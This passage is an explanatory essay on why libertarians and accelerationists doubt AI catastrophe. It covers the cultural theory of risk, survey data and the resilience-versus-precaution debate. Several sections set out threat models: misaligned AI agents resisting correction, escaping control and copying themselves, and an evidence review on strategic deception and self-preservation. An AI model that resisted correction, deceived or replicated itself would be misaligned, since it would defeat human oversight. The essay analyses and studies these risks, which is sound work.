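# Libertarian and accelerationist skepticism of AI catastrophe

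## The individualist in the cultural theory of risk

AI catastrophe is the possibility that artificial intelligence will drive humanity extinct or permanently take control from humans. Some of the people most enthusiastic about technology fear it a great deal, while others with much the same training and the same distrust of government think the fear is mistaken. This alarm can't be explained in the usual way, as dislike of technology or of the companies that profit from it, because both sides include many people who like markets, machines and science fiction.

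The skeptics include effective accelerationists (e/acc), who belong to a movement that began online in 2022 and want AI to advance as fast as market competition can push it. Some venture capitalists, most famously Marc Andreessen, have written manifestos for technological optimism. A few libertarian-leaning economists, including Robin Hanson, Tyler Cowen and Bryan Caplan, doubt that AI will take off suddenly or that doom is likely. The worried technologists who oppose them, such as the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, favor technology in general but think AI catastrophe is likely enough to demand action.

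Ignorance of the arguments may explain part of the split. A survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that respondents who had never heard of basic AI safety terms were notably less concerned, and more inclined to see AI as a controllable tool than as an uncontrollable agent. But ignorance can hardly explain the skepticism of Hanson, who has debated Yudkowsky on the subject since 2008. The cultural theory of risk instead traces what people fear to the kind of society they want to live in. According to the theory, the skeptics doubt AI catastrophe because they are individualists.

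### The argument for AI catastrophe

Writers on the subject state the argument in many ways. Its core is this:

1. Developers will build AI agents (systems that pursue goals over many steps with little supervision) that outdo people at most of what gives people power, such as planning, research and persuasion.
2. Some of these agents will be misaligned: they will pursue aims that their makers and users did not intend.
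3. Almost any aim is easier to reach for an agent that has resources, goes on existing and meets no interference. A capable misaligned agent will therefore tend to resist correction.
4. Since the agent is more capable than the people trying to correct it, it will succeed, and they will have no way to regain control.
5. An agent that nobody can stop, and whose aims leave out human welfare, will kill or permanently disempower humanity.

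Premise 2 can hold even when developers are well-intentioned and careful. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) lists several routes to misalignment. Developers may specify a goal badly, or specify it well and still get a system that learned something else in training, a failure known as goal misgeneralization. The system may also take control of the mechanism that rewards it and give itself high rewards. Premise 3 is called "instrumental convergence" because agents with very different final aims converge on the same means.

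The argument needs both misalignment and loss of control. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) sets out the combinations in a two-by-two table, where only the two failures together are disastrous. People can modify a misaligned system as long as they control it, and an aligned system that has escaped control still acts for human welfare. Another version of the argument skips premise 3. In what the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls "passive" loss of control, people hand important decisions to systems too fast or opaque for meaningful oversight, and no system has to resist anything.

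*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) graded 19 studies of eight properties that bear on loss of control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication (a system's ability to copy itself). The overall verdict was "weakly plausible", which describes the strength and direction of the evidence, not a probability. Strategic deception had the broadest support. The two available studies of autonomous replication pointed in opposite directions, and no study scored high on whether its results would carry over from an artificial test to real use. The models studied date from mid-2025 or before, so the verdict does not cover the stronger ones that companies have released since.

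The argument for AI catastrophe depends on every step, so a skeptic has to reject only one. Cultural theory tries to explain why some people find a step weak and others find it strong, but it does not evaluate the steps themselves.

### Grid, group and the four worldviews

The cultural theory of risk grew out of the work of the British anthropologist Mary Douglas, who argued in the 1960s that beliefs about pollution and taboo help a society maintain its order. *Cultural theory and risk* (Tansey and O'Riordan, 1999) retells one of her cases, the Hima people of Uganda, who believed that contact with women would make cattle sicken and die. The danger to cattle was real, and the belief tied it to a breach of the division between men's and women's roles. Similarly, foul water was a persistent danger in fourteenth-century Europe, but it became a political matter only when persecutors of the Jews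 accused them of poisoning wells.

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky then asked Douglas to apply this thinking to the United States. In *Risk and culture*, Douglas and Wildavsky (1982) tried to explain why Americans had come to feel more endangered while living longer than ever. They pointed to the rise of environmental groups on the "border" of American politics, outside a "center" of markets and hierarchies. A voluntary group without ranks or pay has trouble keeping its members, and a great external danger helps hold them together. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books described the method as explaining a group's choice of causes by what the group needs to stay together.

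Douglas sorted social settings along two dimensions. *Group* is how strongly a person is tied to a bounded collective, and *grid* is how much rules and rank determine what that person may do. A regiment is high on both, while a market is low on both because traders choose their partners and bargain over terms. Combining high and low values gives four types of setting, each with a worldview that makes sense of life within it.

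| Worldview | Grid | Group | Dangers it stresses | Picture of nature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individualist | low | low | war, which stops trade and brings conscription | resilient and bountiful |
| Egalitarian | low | high | technology and industry | fragile |
| Hierarchist | high | high | crime and other deviance | robust within limits |
| Fatalist | high | low | none in particular, since precautions seem futile | capricious |

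The entries on danger follow a summary by Aaron and Adam Wildavsky in the online economics library Econlib, except for the fatalist, whom they leave out. The pictures of nature come from ecology, where a ball on a landscape stands for the stability of an ecosystem. In *Risk and Culture*, a handbook chapter that shares the book's title, John Adams (2016) describes the individualist's ball as resting securely at the bottom of a cup and the egalitarian's as balancing on an upturned cup. People can push the first ball freely because it will roll back, but they should not push the second unless they can prove that the push is safe.

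Adams had British naval and defense staff name examples of each type from military history. They classed the mavericks Patton, Montgomery, Nelson and Napoleon as individualists, Eisenhower and his general staff as hierarchists, and the infantry as fatalists. *Diagram of Theory* (2014) reproduces Douglas's emblem for the individualist, a smug pioneer with a pickaxe.

### Why an individualist should discount technological danger

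Individualists resist admitting the danger because doing so would justify restraints on the free exchange they live by. Wildavsky (1982) explained their attitude more fully in *Pollution as Moral Coercion*, an essay addressed to libertarians. In an individualist culture, he wrote, "risk is opportunity", because without uncertainty there would be no reward. Markets are useful because nobody knows beforehand what people will want or which method will supply it. If someone did know, planning would be better. Individualists can therefore be cheerful about the future without claiming to foresee it, because they trust a method of coping with surprises. Wildavsky later built a doctrine of safety on this idea.

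Individualists' moral defense of unequal rewards is that enterprise adds to everyone's welfare. That defense would fail if the stock of good things were fixed, because one person's gain would be another's loss. In *The Cultural Construction of Nature and the Natural Destruction of Culture* (1984), the anthropologist Michael Thompson therefore argues that individualists need a nature that rewards skill with abundance, just as egalitarians need a strictly limited one to justify equal shares. He had watched a distinguished ecologist mention natural resources in front of a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, who immediately objected that nature supplies only raw materials and that human ingenuity turns them into resources.

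The scale of the danger also matters. Wildavsky observed that people can repair a broken machine or replace a defective technology, but a threat to human life itself rules out small adjustments and leaves only radical change. He was writing about ecological doom, which he thought egalitarian groups invoked because no smaller threat would serve their purposes. AI catastrophe fits his description of such a threat at least as well. It would be global and irreversible, and many who warn of it ask for controls before the harm appears. If he is right, individualists should resist that warning more strongly than the claim that a chatbot gives bad medical advice. His account of who raises such alarms fits AI less well, since the technologists who worry about it are mostly not egalitarians who hate commerce.

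Individualists have a further reason to dispute the facts. According to Adams, when Britain debated compulsory seat belts, individualists argued that people should be free to take any risk that endangered no one else. That principle does not cover a technology that might kill billions of bystanders. An individualist who accepted all five premises above would struggle to oppose every restraint on AI in the name of liberty. Rejecting a premise is easier, so individualism is likely to shape beliefs about what AI systems will do.

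### Kahan's version: attitudes in place of social settings

Much of the later evidence comes from cultural cognition, a revised theory that the Yale law professor Dan Kahan and his colleagues developed. Earlier researchers had given people a separate questionnaire for each worldview, and the same person could score high on two worldviews that are supposed to exclude each other. *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk* describes the two scales that replaced these questionnaires. The grid scale runs from hierarchy to egalitarianism and the group scale from individualism to communitarianism, so each respondent has a single position on the map.

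Kahan also replaced Douglas and Wildavsky's explanation with psychological mechanisms. They had held that people form beliefs about danger because those beliefs support their way of life, which critics thought attributed purposes to whole societies. In identity-protective cognition, one of Kahan's mechanisms, people unconsciously fit their beliefs to those of the group that gives them status and esteem. In biased assimilation, they accept the evidence that suits them and dismiss the rest. Kahan and his colleagues tested biased assimilation using nanotechnology, which most Americans had heard little or nothing about. Without information, people with opposed worldviews judged it similarly. After reading the same balanced account of its risks and benefits, 86 percent of hierarchical individualists thought the benefits were greater, compared with 23 percent of egalitarian communitarians.

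Not everyone accepts this as the same theory. Tansey and O'Riordan object that using questionnaires turns an account of social settings into a set of personality types. Some cultural theorists go further and hold that people change their outlook as they move between institutions. Kahan replies that the theory was meant to explain lasting political conflict, which requires people with fairly stable beliefs. The difference affects who counts as an individualist. Douglas would classify a venture capitalist as an individualist because he works in a shifting network of deals, while Kahan would do so because of his questionnaire answers.

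The two maps also differ in the high-grid, low-group corner. Douglas put the fatalist there, while Kahan puts the "Marlboro Man", a rancher who resents outside interference but rules his ranch hands, wife and children by rank. Kahan found such hierarchical individualists the most dismissive of environmental risk. Douglas's individualist, low on both dimensions, corresponds to Kahan's *egalitarian* individualist, for whom one scale predicts more concern about risk and the other less. A programmer who wants neither a boss nor a regulator belongs in that corner, so Kahan's version gives a weaker prediction of how he will see a new danger.

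### Individualist, libertarian, technophile

Writers on AI politics often use "individualist", "libertarian" and "technophile" interchangeably. An individualist prefers free exchange and competition to rules and collective control throughout social life. A libertarian holds a view about the state, roughly that it should use force only to protect persons and property. A technophile likes technology. Wildavsky calls individualism the culture from which libertarianism comes, which helps explain why the two partly overlap. Kahan's scale makes them harder to tell apart because many of its individualism items are complaints about government, such as the claim that regulations are almost always a waste of time and money.

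Technophilia, individualism and libertarianism do not always go together. Thompson's physicist was a technophile, and Thompson classes him as an individualist, an entrepreneur at the center of a large personal network. Yet he worked on the Manhattan Project in his youth and later led a vast national laboratory, a state-funded career at odds with strict libertarianism. Technophiles need not be individualists either. Wildavsky noted that communists and capitalists were allies on technology, the communists because they trusted their own hierarchy to correct its mistakes.

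The case that matters most for AI is the libertarian who expects disaster. Manuel Klausner, a libertarian lawyer who replied to Wildavsky in the same journal, agreed that individualists tend to be optimists. But he saw no inconsistency in a libertarian "doomsdayer" who did not call for remedies that initiate coercion. A technologist can easily worry about AI catastrophe, but avoiding calls for coercion is harder because the proposed remedies include laws that would stop people from building things.

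### What the theory leaves open

None of this shows that the skeptics are wrong. Douglas complained that readers took the "social construction" of risk to mean that risks are not real, and suggested "construal" as a better word. Thompson likewise holds that societies select which dangers to notice, and that events in nature sometimes show the selection to be wrong. Wildavsky agreed that evidence matters, but he was less careful in practice. He declared the increase in environmental damage "nonexistent" and explained the belief in it by the needs of egalitarian groups, but explaining why people hold a belief does not show that it is false.

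People also use this kind of argument against those who worry about AI. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks opinions on AI risk into chains of reasoning, records speakers who attribute the fear to a century of fiction about robot takeovers, and one who attributes it to men's anxiety about losing status to smarter machines. Whether fiction or status anxiety explains the fear, or individualism explains the skepticism, doesn't determine whether all five premises hold. Wildavsky recalled that in his youth nothing had seemed as certainly safe as asbestos. According to figures on Econlib, chlorinated tap water kills fewer Americans than lightning does. An individualist who dismissed warnings about both would have acted as the theory predicts, but would have been wrong about asbestos.

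## Whether individualist values predict attitudes to AI

If cultural theory is right, people who score high on individualism should worry less about AI than others and be less willing to see it controlled. *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2022) came closest to testing this. It surveyed 3,524 US adults in spring 2021, recruited through an online panel to match the census on age, gender, ethnicity and region. It also surveyed 425 students finishing an AI course in Georgia Tech's online master's programs in computing. Most of the students already had technical jobs, though only 11.8 percent worked directly in AI.

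### Individualism among the public and among computing students

Both groups first answered questions about four values. The researchers took individualism and egalitarianism from Kahan's scales, where egalitarianism is the opposite of hierarchy, and added general risk aversion and techno-skepticism. Respondents then said whether AI would benefit them and society, and whether they supported its use, its "careful management" and government regulation of it. They answered for AI in general and for particular applications, from medical diagnosis to autonomous weapons.

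To analyze the public's answers, the researchers used a structural equation model, which estimates several linked regressions at once. In simplified form it has two equations:

benefit = *a* × values + *b* × demographics + error

support = *c* × benefit + *d* × values + *e* × demographics + error

Values can affect support directly (*d*) or indirectly, by changing how much benefit a person sees in AI (*a* × *c*). Both *a* and *d* were then set to zero to remove the values' influence and check how much of the variation in people's answers the model could still explain.

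| Answer | Variance explained, full model | Variance explained without the values |
|---|---|---|
| AI benefits me | 0.274 | 0.134 |
| AI benefits society | 0.262 | 0.110 |
| Support for use | 0.470 | 0.461 |
| Support for careful management | 0.235 | 0.090 |
| Support for government regulation | 0.201 | 0.084 |

Individualism predicted more support for using AI, consistent with the theory. Removing the values from the model barely changes the figure for use because perceived benefit remains and predicts support for use well. The researchers urge caution about that figure because the model fitted support for use poorly. Perceived benefit was a much weaker predictor of support for regulation, which was more closely related to individualism and political orientation. Older and more conservative respondents saw less benefit in AI and were less supportive of both using and regulating it. City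 dwellers and people with high incomes tended to favor both. Enthusiasm for AI and opposition to regulating it are therefore separate attitudes, and an explanation of one may not explain the other.

The fall from 0.201 to 0.084 can't all be attributed to individualism, because the researchers removed four values together. One of them, techno-skepticism, is very close to the attitude it is supposed to explain. To measure it, the researchers asked people whether they agreed that "technology has become dangerous and unmanageable".

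Egalitarianism also predicted support for AI. This fits poorly with the theory, which predicts that egalitarians will fear technology, as they did in Kahan's earlier work. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that people may expect automated systems to weaken some social hierarchies. The result is less of a problem for explaining the skeptics in particular. If both values raise support for AI, egalitarian individualists, such as a programmer who wants neither a boss nor a regulator, should be among its strongest supporters. But the researchers estimated the effect of each value separately and did not test the combination.

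The students were less individualist than the public by 0.53 points on a standardized scale, about half a standard deviation, and somewhat more egalitarian. Yet their support for using AI was 1.17 points higher on a five-point scale. Individualism cannot explain that gap, because the students' lower individualism would predict less support. Their lower techno-skepticism explains it better, and so may their youth, income and technical knowledge. Despite their enthusiasm, they supported regulation about as much as the public did. Nationality may account for some of the difference in individualism, since more than a third of students in the computer science program were neither US citizens nor permanent residents.

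The survey took place about 18 months before the release of ChatGPT. Its introduction described AI as software that identifies people in photographs, diagnoses skin cancer and blocks spam. It had no questions about catastrophe. A technologist who wanted AI in hospitals and cars but expected a far more capable system to kill everyone would have counted as an enthusiast.

### Why conservatives and individualists differ

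In *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, Castelo and Ward (2021) seem to report the opposite result. Across five survey experiments, political conservatives trusted AI less and were less comfortable with it. For the first experiment, Castelo and Ward recruited 400 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and had them read about the promise of AI and its risks, including the risk that AI might become more intelligent than humans, develop its own goals and hurt people. Participants then rated how risky it was to rely on AI, and how comfortable they would be doing so, for medical tasks, for driverless cars and in general.

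Each additional standard deviation of social conservatism was associated with 0.13 to 0.19 standard deviations less comfort with AI, after adjustment for age, gender, income and education. For medicine and cars, conservatives were less comfortable mostly because they thought AI was more dangerous. Later experiments found the same pattern for tasks where failure would be serious, but not for trivial tasks. However, conservatism did not significantly predict how risky people thought AI was *in general*, even though they had just read about machines turning on humans.

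Castelo and Ward focused on social conservatism, a preference for tradition and stability. Individualists don't share this preference, because disruption creates openings for newcomers. In the terms of cultural theory, a social conservative is closer to a hierarchist. Americans tend to confuse social conservatives with individualists because both often vote Republican and complain about regulators. The survey by O’Shaughnessy and colleagues measured the two outlooks separately and found that conservatism predicted less support for the use of AI, while individualism predicted more. A poll that records only party, or only "conservative" and "liberal", mixes these effects, which may cancel out.

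Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025), in *How political orientation shapes attitudes to AI*, separate the two in another way. They placed British respondents on a left-right scale and a separate libertarian-authoritarian scale. They asked how beneficial and how worrying people found eight uses of AI, then subtracted concern from benefit to get a score between -3 and +3. The table compares the third of respondents at each end of each scale on five of the uses.

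| Use of AI | Left | Right | Libertarian | Authoritarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition in policing | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Deciding welfare eligibility | -0.6 | 0.2 | -0.5 | 0.2 |
| Large language models | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Robotic care assistants | -0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | -0.2 |
| Driverless cars | -0.7 | -0.7 | -0.4 | -0.9 |

Libertarians were more positive than authoritarians about machines that a person might choose to use, such as driverless cars, and less positive about AI used by the police or the welfare office. An individualist might well judge AI by who controls it. But "libertarian" here means roughly the opposite of favoring authority and social order, while attitudes to markets are measured on the left-right scale. That helps explain why 77 percent of these libertarians said that laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI, compared with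 67 percent of authoritarians. The equivalent of an American libertarian would be both libertarian and on the right, a combination that Sippy and colleagues did not report separately. They also found that income and digital skills were more strongly related to views on regulation than either political scale was.

### Party and worry since 2021

Americans have become more worried about AI since the 2021 survey. According to Pew Research Center (2026), the share who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life was 37 percent in November 2021 and 38 percent in December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out. By summer 2023 it had reached 52 percent, and in June 2026 it was 52 percent again.

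Views within the parties moved more. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, show that Republicans were more worried than Democrats from 2021 until 2025. The share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited rose from 31 percent in 2021 to 51 percent in June 2025, while the Republican share fell nine points in the last two of those years, to 50 percent.

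The parties have since switched positions, at least on the speed of development. AP-NORC, a polling center that the Associated Press runs with the research organization NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults in September 2026. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64 percent said AI was developing too quickly in the United States, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans. Only 8 percent said it was developing too slowly, so accelerationists are a small minority even in the party friendlier to them.

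Individualism does not explain these shifts in opinion well. If it determined how much people worried about AI, the more pro-market party should have been less worried throughout, but for several years it was more worried. Worldviews are also supposed to be fairly stable, at least in Kahan's version of the theory. People may instead be following their parties. The Washington Times (2026) reports a poll in which Democrats and Republicans viewed AI companies about equally favorably in 2024 but very differently two years later, after a Republican administration had begun promoting AI and deregulation.

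Trust in regulators shows a similar pattern. Anderson and Bishop report that in March 2025, with a Republican president in office, 54 percent of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36 percent of Democrats. An individualist's distrust of regulators should not depend so much on who is in power.

Party also predicts what people expect AI to do to the economy. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey in which Sophie Borwein and colleagues asked roughly 6,000 Americans and Canadians who would gain and lose from AI. Those who saw AI as a threat to jobs and consumers favored restricting it, while optimists preferred to help workers adapt, and the two outlooks aligned with existing political preferences. Loss of control seems to divide the parties less than economics does. In the AP-NORC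 poll, about eight in ten adults wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority, with similar shares in both parties. But people can want human control without expecting to lose it, as many skeptics of catastrophe do.

### How much a worldview can explain

Critics of cultural theory have long objected that its scales explain little of how people's fears differ. The figures for AI give this objection some support, although they come from related measures rather than the grid and group scales. In the first experiment by Castelo and Ward, social conservatism alone explained at most 5 percent of the variance in comfort with AI or perceived risk.

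Flanders and Nungsari (2026), in *Conditional Values*, found an even weaker relationship. They used provisional World Values Survey data on 40,960 people in 24 countries, whom interviewers had asked whether AI is good or bad for humanity. The researchers sorted people into eleven groups by their values and social position, leaving AI attitudes out of the sorting. Among those with an opinion, the group they call "secular private-choice individualists" was the most favorable to AI, at 62.2 percent. But three religious groups also passed 60 percent, and membership of a group explained only 0.70 percent of the variance in answers. (These individualists favor choice in sex and family life, which does not make them champions of free markets.)

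The best single predictor was whether a person thinks science and technology make the world better. It was among the leading predictors in all 24 countries, though its strength varied. *Who Is Skeptical About Scientific Innovation?*, a 2023 article that compared several worldview measures among 614 people in the Netherlands, found that spirituality was a key predictor of skepticism about AI, nanotechnology and human gene editing. Bastiaan Rutjens, one of the researchers, told the University of Amsterdam (2023) that political ideology is usually not the main source of such doubts. These results suggest that liking technology in general does more than individualism to make people like AI. But technologists who worry about AI also like technology, so this can't explain why they disagree with people who are skeptical of AI catastrophe.

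Critics also complain that the result depends on the questionnaire. When O'Shaughnessy and colleagues tested Kahan's short scales in two pilot surveys, answers to questions meant to measure the same value were not very consistent with each other. They dropped the negatively worded questions and kept four positively worded ones for each value, which worked better but made their results harder to compare with his. Kahan's two scales are supposed to measure different things, yet the correlation between them has ranged from about 0.2 in one study to above 0.7 in another. The scales also lack separate measures of hierarchy and fatalism.

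Defenders of the theory reply that small effects are normal in surveys, where people answer carelessly and each attitude has many causes. Worldviews often still predict fears after researchers adjust for age, sex and education. Kahan argues that his scales predict better than the older ones. Other defenders blame the questionnaires and say case studies are better evidence. That may be fair, but if questionnaires measure worldviews too badly to refute the theory, they are also weak evidence for it.

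*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 study of preferences for regulation with 14,239 observations, found that political ideology had small effects compared with seeing AI as a high risk. *Understanding support for AI regulation*, a 2025 study of attitudes toward European rules, found that ideology mattered less than whether people thought existing policy was adequate. Cultural theorists would expect both results because they think worldview affects attitudes by shaping how dangerous something looks. An analysis that holds perceived risk constant removes the path through which they think individualism acts. To test their claim, researchers need to measure worldview first and then see whether it predicts perceived risk.

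There seems to be no published study that measures grid and group among AI researchers or technology investors, the people whose views the theory is supposed to explain here. The Georgia Tech students come closest, but only about 50 of them worked directly in AI. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, a 2025 survey, included AI researchers, but it covered their views on machines that might have experiences of their own. It related those views to traits such as religiosity and to the researchers' use of generative AI.

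The claim that the skeptics are individualists therefore rests on what they write and the policies they support. That evidence is partly circular, since opposition to AI regulation is part of what individualism is meant to explain. Individualism could be weakly related to attitudes to AI among the general public and still strongly related among the few people who write manifestos about AI. But the Georgia Tech results make it unsafe to assume that technically trained people are enthusiastic about AI because they are individualists.

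## Learning from errors versus preventing them

Skeptics also make an argument that does not depend on anyone's worldview, which is that people become safer mainly by trying things, making mistakes and fixing them. A government that blocks new technology until someone proves it safe will prevent some mistakes, but it will also stop people from learning and may leave them in more danger. Aaron Wildavsky and others developed this theory for chemicals and reactors long before many people worried about AI catastrophe.

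### Anticipation and resilience

Wildavsky gave the theory its fullest form in *Searching for Safety* (1988), where he distinguished two strategies. Under *anticipation*, people predict dangers and prevent the damage. Under *resilience*, they wait for dangers to appear and learn from the damage how to recover in better shape. *Carrying the Fire*, an essay on the book, quotes his description of anticipation as "a mode of control by a central mind". Resilience doesn't require central control because anyone who encounters a problem can respond to it.

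Wildavsky criticized "trial without error", the demand that nobody try anything that might go wrong. He thought resilience usually worked better, though he agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. He and Mary Douglas had argued in their 1982 book that suppressing a risk in one place often moves it to another, where people are not used to it. People who no longer face the old risk may also be less able to cope when conditions change.

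Wildavsky also held that "wealthier is healthier". *Risks in the Modern World*, a summary from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, explains that richer people can buy better food, live in safer neighborhoods and see doctors more often. A rule that makes people poorer therefore leads to deaths, even if nobody can name the victims. Wildavsky wanted every safety regulation to save more people than it killed. Suppose a rule prevents ten deaths a year and costs a billion dollars. If every 50 million dollars of lost income leads to one extra death, the rule causes twenty. The result depends heavily on the 50 million dollar figure, which is hard to estimate because health also makes people richer.

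Wildavsky's distrust of central decision-makers resembles an older argument about economic planning. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that nobody ever knows everyone's preferences and all the available resources, because this knowledge exists only in scattered and often conflicting pieces that many people hold. If a planner did have all of it, finding the best use for the resources would be a mathematical problem. Hayek wrote that the dispute over planning is about whether one authority should plan for the whole economy or many individuals should do the planning. A regulator who must decide whether an AI system is safe for hospitals has a similar problem, since doctors, nurses and engineers each know part of the answer.

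Hayek's argument applies imperfectly to AI safety. Prices convey what people know about scarce goods, but a harm to bystanders usually has no price. Some knowledge about AI is also concentrated in the few companies that build the most advanced models and can test them before anyone else uses them. His argument is therefore stronger against a regulator who tries to judge every use of AI than against one who assesses whether a particular model will stay under control.

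### The precautionary principle and its rivals

Environmental treaties made anticipation into a rule, the precautionary principle, which tells governments to restrict a possibly very harmful activity until someone has shown that it is safe. Its wording varies a good deal. The philosopher Max More, in *The Proactionary Principle*, separates a weak form, which covers only serious or irreversible harm, from a strong form, which covers lesser harms too. His main examples differ in other ways as well:

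| | Rio Declaration, 1992 (weak) | Wingspread Declaration, 1999 (strong) |
|---|---|---|
| Threats covered | serious or irreversible damage | any harm to health or the environment |
| Cost of precautions | they must be cost-effective | not mentioned |
| Burden of proof | not mentioned | on whoever proposes the activity |

Both versions allow precautions before scientists are certain about cause and effect. More also attacks a much stricter version, which he does not attribute to anyone. It would bar people from developing a technology without scientific proof that it will do no harm.

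After a 2004 conference of the Extropy Institute, a group devoted to improving human beings through technology, More listed six objections to the precautionary principle. He argued that people who apply it imagine the worst case for a new technology while assuming that doing without it is harmless. In his view, they also neglect established dangers such as infection, forget that restrictions can damage health, and overlook the technology's benefits. They put the burden of proof on innovators and abandon the common-law approach, which holds people liable for the injuries they cause in proportion to how foreseeable the risk was.

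He says that all versions of the principle are inadequate, but most of these objections apply mainly to the strong form. The weak form allows only cost-effective measures, so a government has to count their costs, and it covers only serious or irreversible harm, so a government can't use it to ban a chemical over a trivial side effect. Marc Andreessen's manifesto names the precautionary principle as an enemy without distinguishing between the two forms. Someone who wants to restrict AI only where it might kill everyone needs only the weak form, though they may also need a rule about who bears the burden of proof, which the weak form lacks.

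More's *proactionary principle* puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, who must show that the possible harm is both significantly probable and severe, and propose measures proportionate to it. On Econlib in 2007, Bryan Caplan recommended More's essay and highlighted its advice to deal with proven threats before hypothetical ones and to treat technological risks on the same basis as natural ones. Caplan said he had already defended "blanket skepticism" about supposedly impending disasters.

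More's principle gives conflicting guidance on AI catastrophe. He gives priority to human life and to irreversible effects, which favors acting against the risk. But he also puts immediate threats before distant ones and more certain threats before less certain ones, which favors waiting. His preference for measures with a high "expectation value" may settle the matter in favor of action, since a 1 percent chance of killing eight billion people is 80 million expected deaths. A skeptic who accepts More's principle therefore has to argue that the probability is far lower, or that the proposed restrictions would not reduce it.

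### Thierer on existential risk

Adam Thierer, an analyst at the free-market think tank R Street Institute, has done the most to apply these ideas to AI policy. His default rule is *permissionless innovation*, under which people may develop and use new technology unless someone shows a specific harm. He discusses the worst cases in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023). He wants to reserve the word "existential" for threats to humanity's survival, and warns that applying it to social media will make people ignore real dangers.

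The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that humanity cannot approach existential risks by trial and error, because it may not survive the first error. Thierer does not really dispute this, but he replies that this risk does not make precaution the right default, because stopping technological development would require control over inventors everywhere, which he considers unrealistic and a catastrophe in itself. Bostrom favors slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, rather than stopping development altogether, and admits that this would be hard to carry out.

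Thierer concedes that autonomous weapons pose risks that everyone would call "tangible, irreversible and catastrophic", and that avoiding them may require some precautionary regulation. He also accepts precaution for some narrower uses, such as pervasive facial recognition by the police. He does not extend the concession to machine superintelligence, partly because he thinks regulators could not control it. Inspectors can track a drone because it is a physical object, he argues, but software is information, and people can do AI research at home on ordinary computers. This argument was stronger for small models than for the largest ones, which developers train in enormous data centers.

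On his website, Thierer accuses some policymakers of replacing a hypothetical existential risk from powerful AI with what he considers a real one, authoritarian government control of computation (*Articles by Adam Thierer*). Wildavsky preferred resilience for a different reason, that people can usually recover from their errors. Thierer's argument would still apply if they could not, because he argues that prevention would fail or do more damage than the thing prevented. Even if he is right about prevention, AI could still be unsafe.

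### Four premises and three technologies

The argument for learning from errors rests on four premises:

1. People cannot foresee most of the harms of a new technology.
2. Trials reveal these harms.
3. The errors are survivable, so that people are still there to learn from them.
4. People can correct an error faster than its harm spreads.

No technology automatically satisfies all four premises. Lodge (2009) points out in an article on public management that different technologies need different responses to their accidents, and that governments have to decide how much anticipation and how much resilience each one requires. Nuclear power, vaccines and self-replicating software, for example, differ widely in how well they fit the premises.

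Nuclear engineers foresaw the general danger of a meltdown but not every way it could happen. At the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, a valve stuck open, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling water. Part of the core melted. The containment building, which engineers had designed for accidents they could not predict in detail, kept in most of the radioactive material. So premise 1 is true of the details but not of the general danger, and foreseeing the general danger limited the harm from the surprise. A rare side effect of a vaccine is often a true surprise. A computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, can surprise even its author. Robert Morris, a graduate student, misjudged how fast his 1988 worm would copy itself, and it crippled thousands of computers.

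Trials reveal harms, but they sometimes have to be very large to do so. In 1999 the manufacturer of RotaShield, a vaccine against a cause of severe diarrhea, withdrew it because it caused bowel obstruction in roughly one infant in 10,000. The trials before approval had been too small to establish this. Yet those trials show that learning from experience doesn't require permissionless innovation. Vaccine developers must get approval at each stage and start with small groups, which limits the damage done by the errors they learn from.

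People must also act on what a trial reveals. Tests in Lithuania in 1983 revealed a dangerous flaw in the control rods of Soviet RBMK reactors, but the authorities did not correct it before it contributed to the Chernobyl disaster three years later. Thierer argues that regulation "clobbered the learning curve" for nuclear power in the United States. It may well have slowed learning about how to build cheap reactors, but Chernobyl suggests that more trials would not have been enough without institutions that shared bad news.

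The whole theory depends on premise 3. In *The Prophylactic Presidency* (1978), Wildavsky and Sanford Weiner described a society whose members see their situation as so precarious that the slightest error could spread through the system and cause catastrophe. They wrote that such a society would need to anticipate difficulties "from which we could not recover". Four days after the accident at Three Mile Island, Wildavsky wrote *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter to the editor of *American Scientist*. He denied that the accident refuted his claim that taking no risks is the greatest risk of all, and argued that accidents show that risk is part of life. He could have said the same after almost any accident, so his reply doesn't show which technologies satisfy the premise.

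All three technologies have satisfied it so far. The Chernobyl accident killed people and left land that is still largely uninhabited, but engineers learned from it and modified the remaining reactors of that type. In 1955 some batches of polio vaccine from Cutter Laboratories contained live virus, which paralyzed about 200 people and killed ten. Officials withdrew the batches, tightened their testing and resumed vaccination.

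Correction was possible in the Cutter case partly because vaccine reaches people one dose at a time, and doctors can stop giving it. A reactor stays in one place, although its fallout spreads. Self-replicating software, by contrast, spreads without anyone distributing it. The Slammer worm of 2003 infected most of the vulnerable computers on the internet in about ten minutes, even though Microsoft had released a fix six months earlier. Premise 4 failed badly in this case, but the damage was limited because Slammer carried no instructions to destroy data, and administrators could restart their machines and block the traffic.

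A misaligned AI system that could copy itself would resemble the worm more than the reactor or the vaccine. Unlike Slammer, it might also notice attempts to correct it and work around them. Experience with reactors and vaccines is poor evidence that no such system will exist or that other AI systems would contain it, though the skeptics could still be right about either. The first premise is also in tension with the third, because if people can't foresee the harms of AI, they can't be very confident that all of those harms will be survivable.

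### Many separate trials or one shared trial

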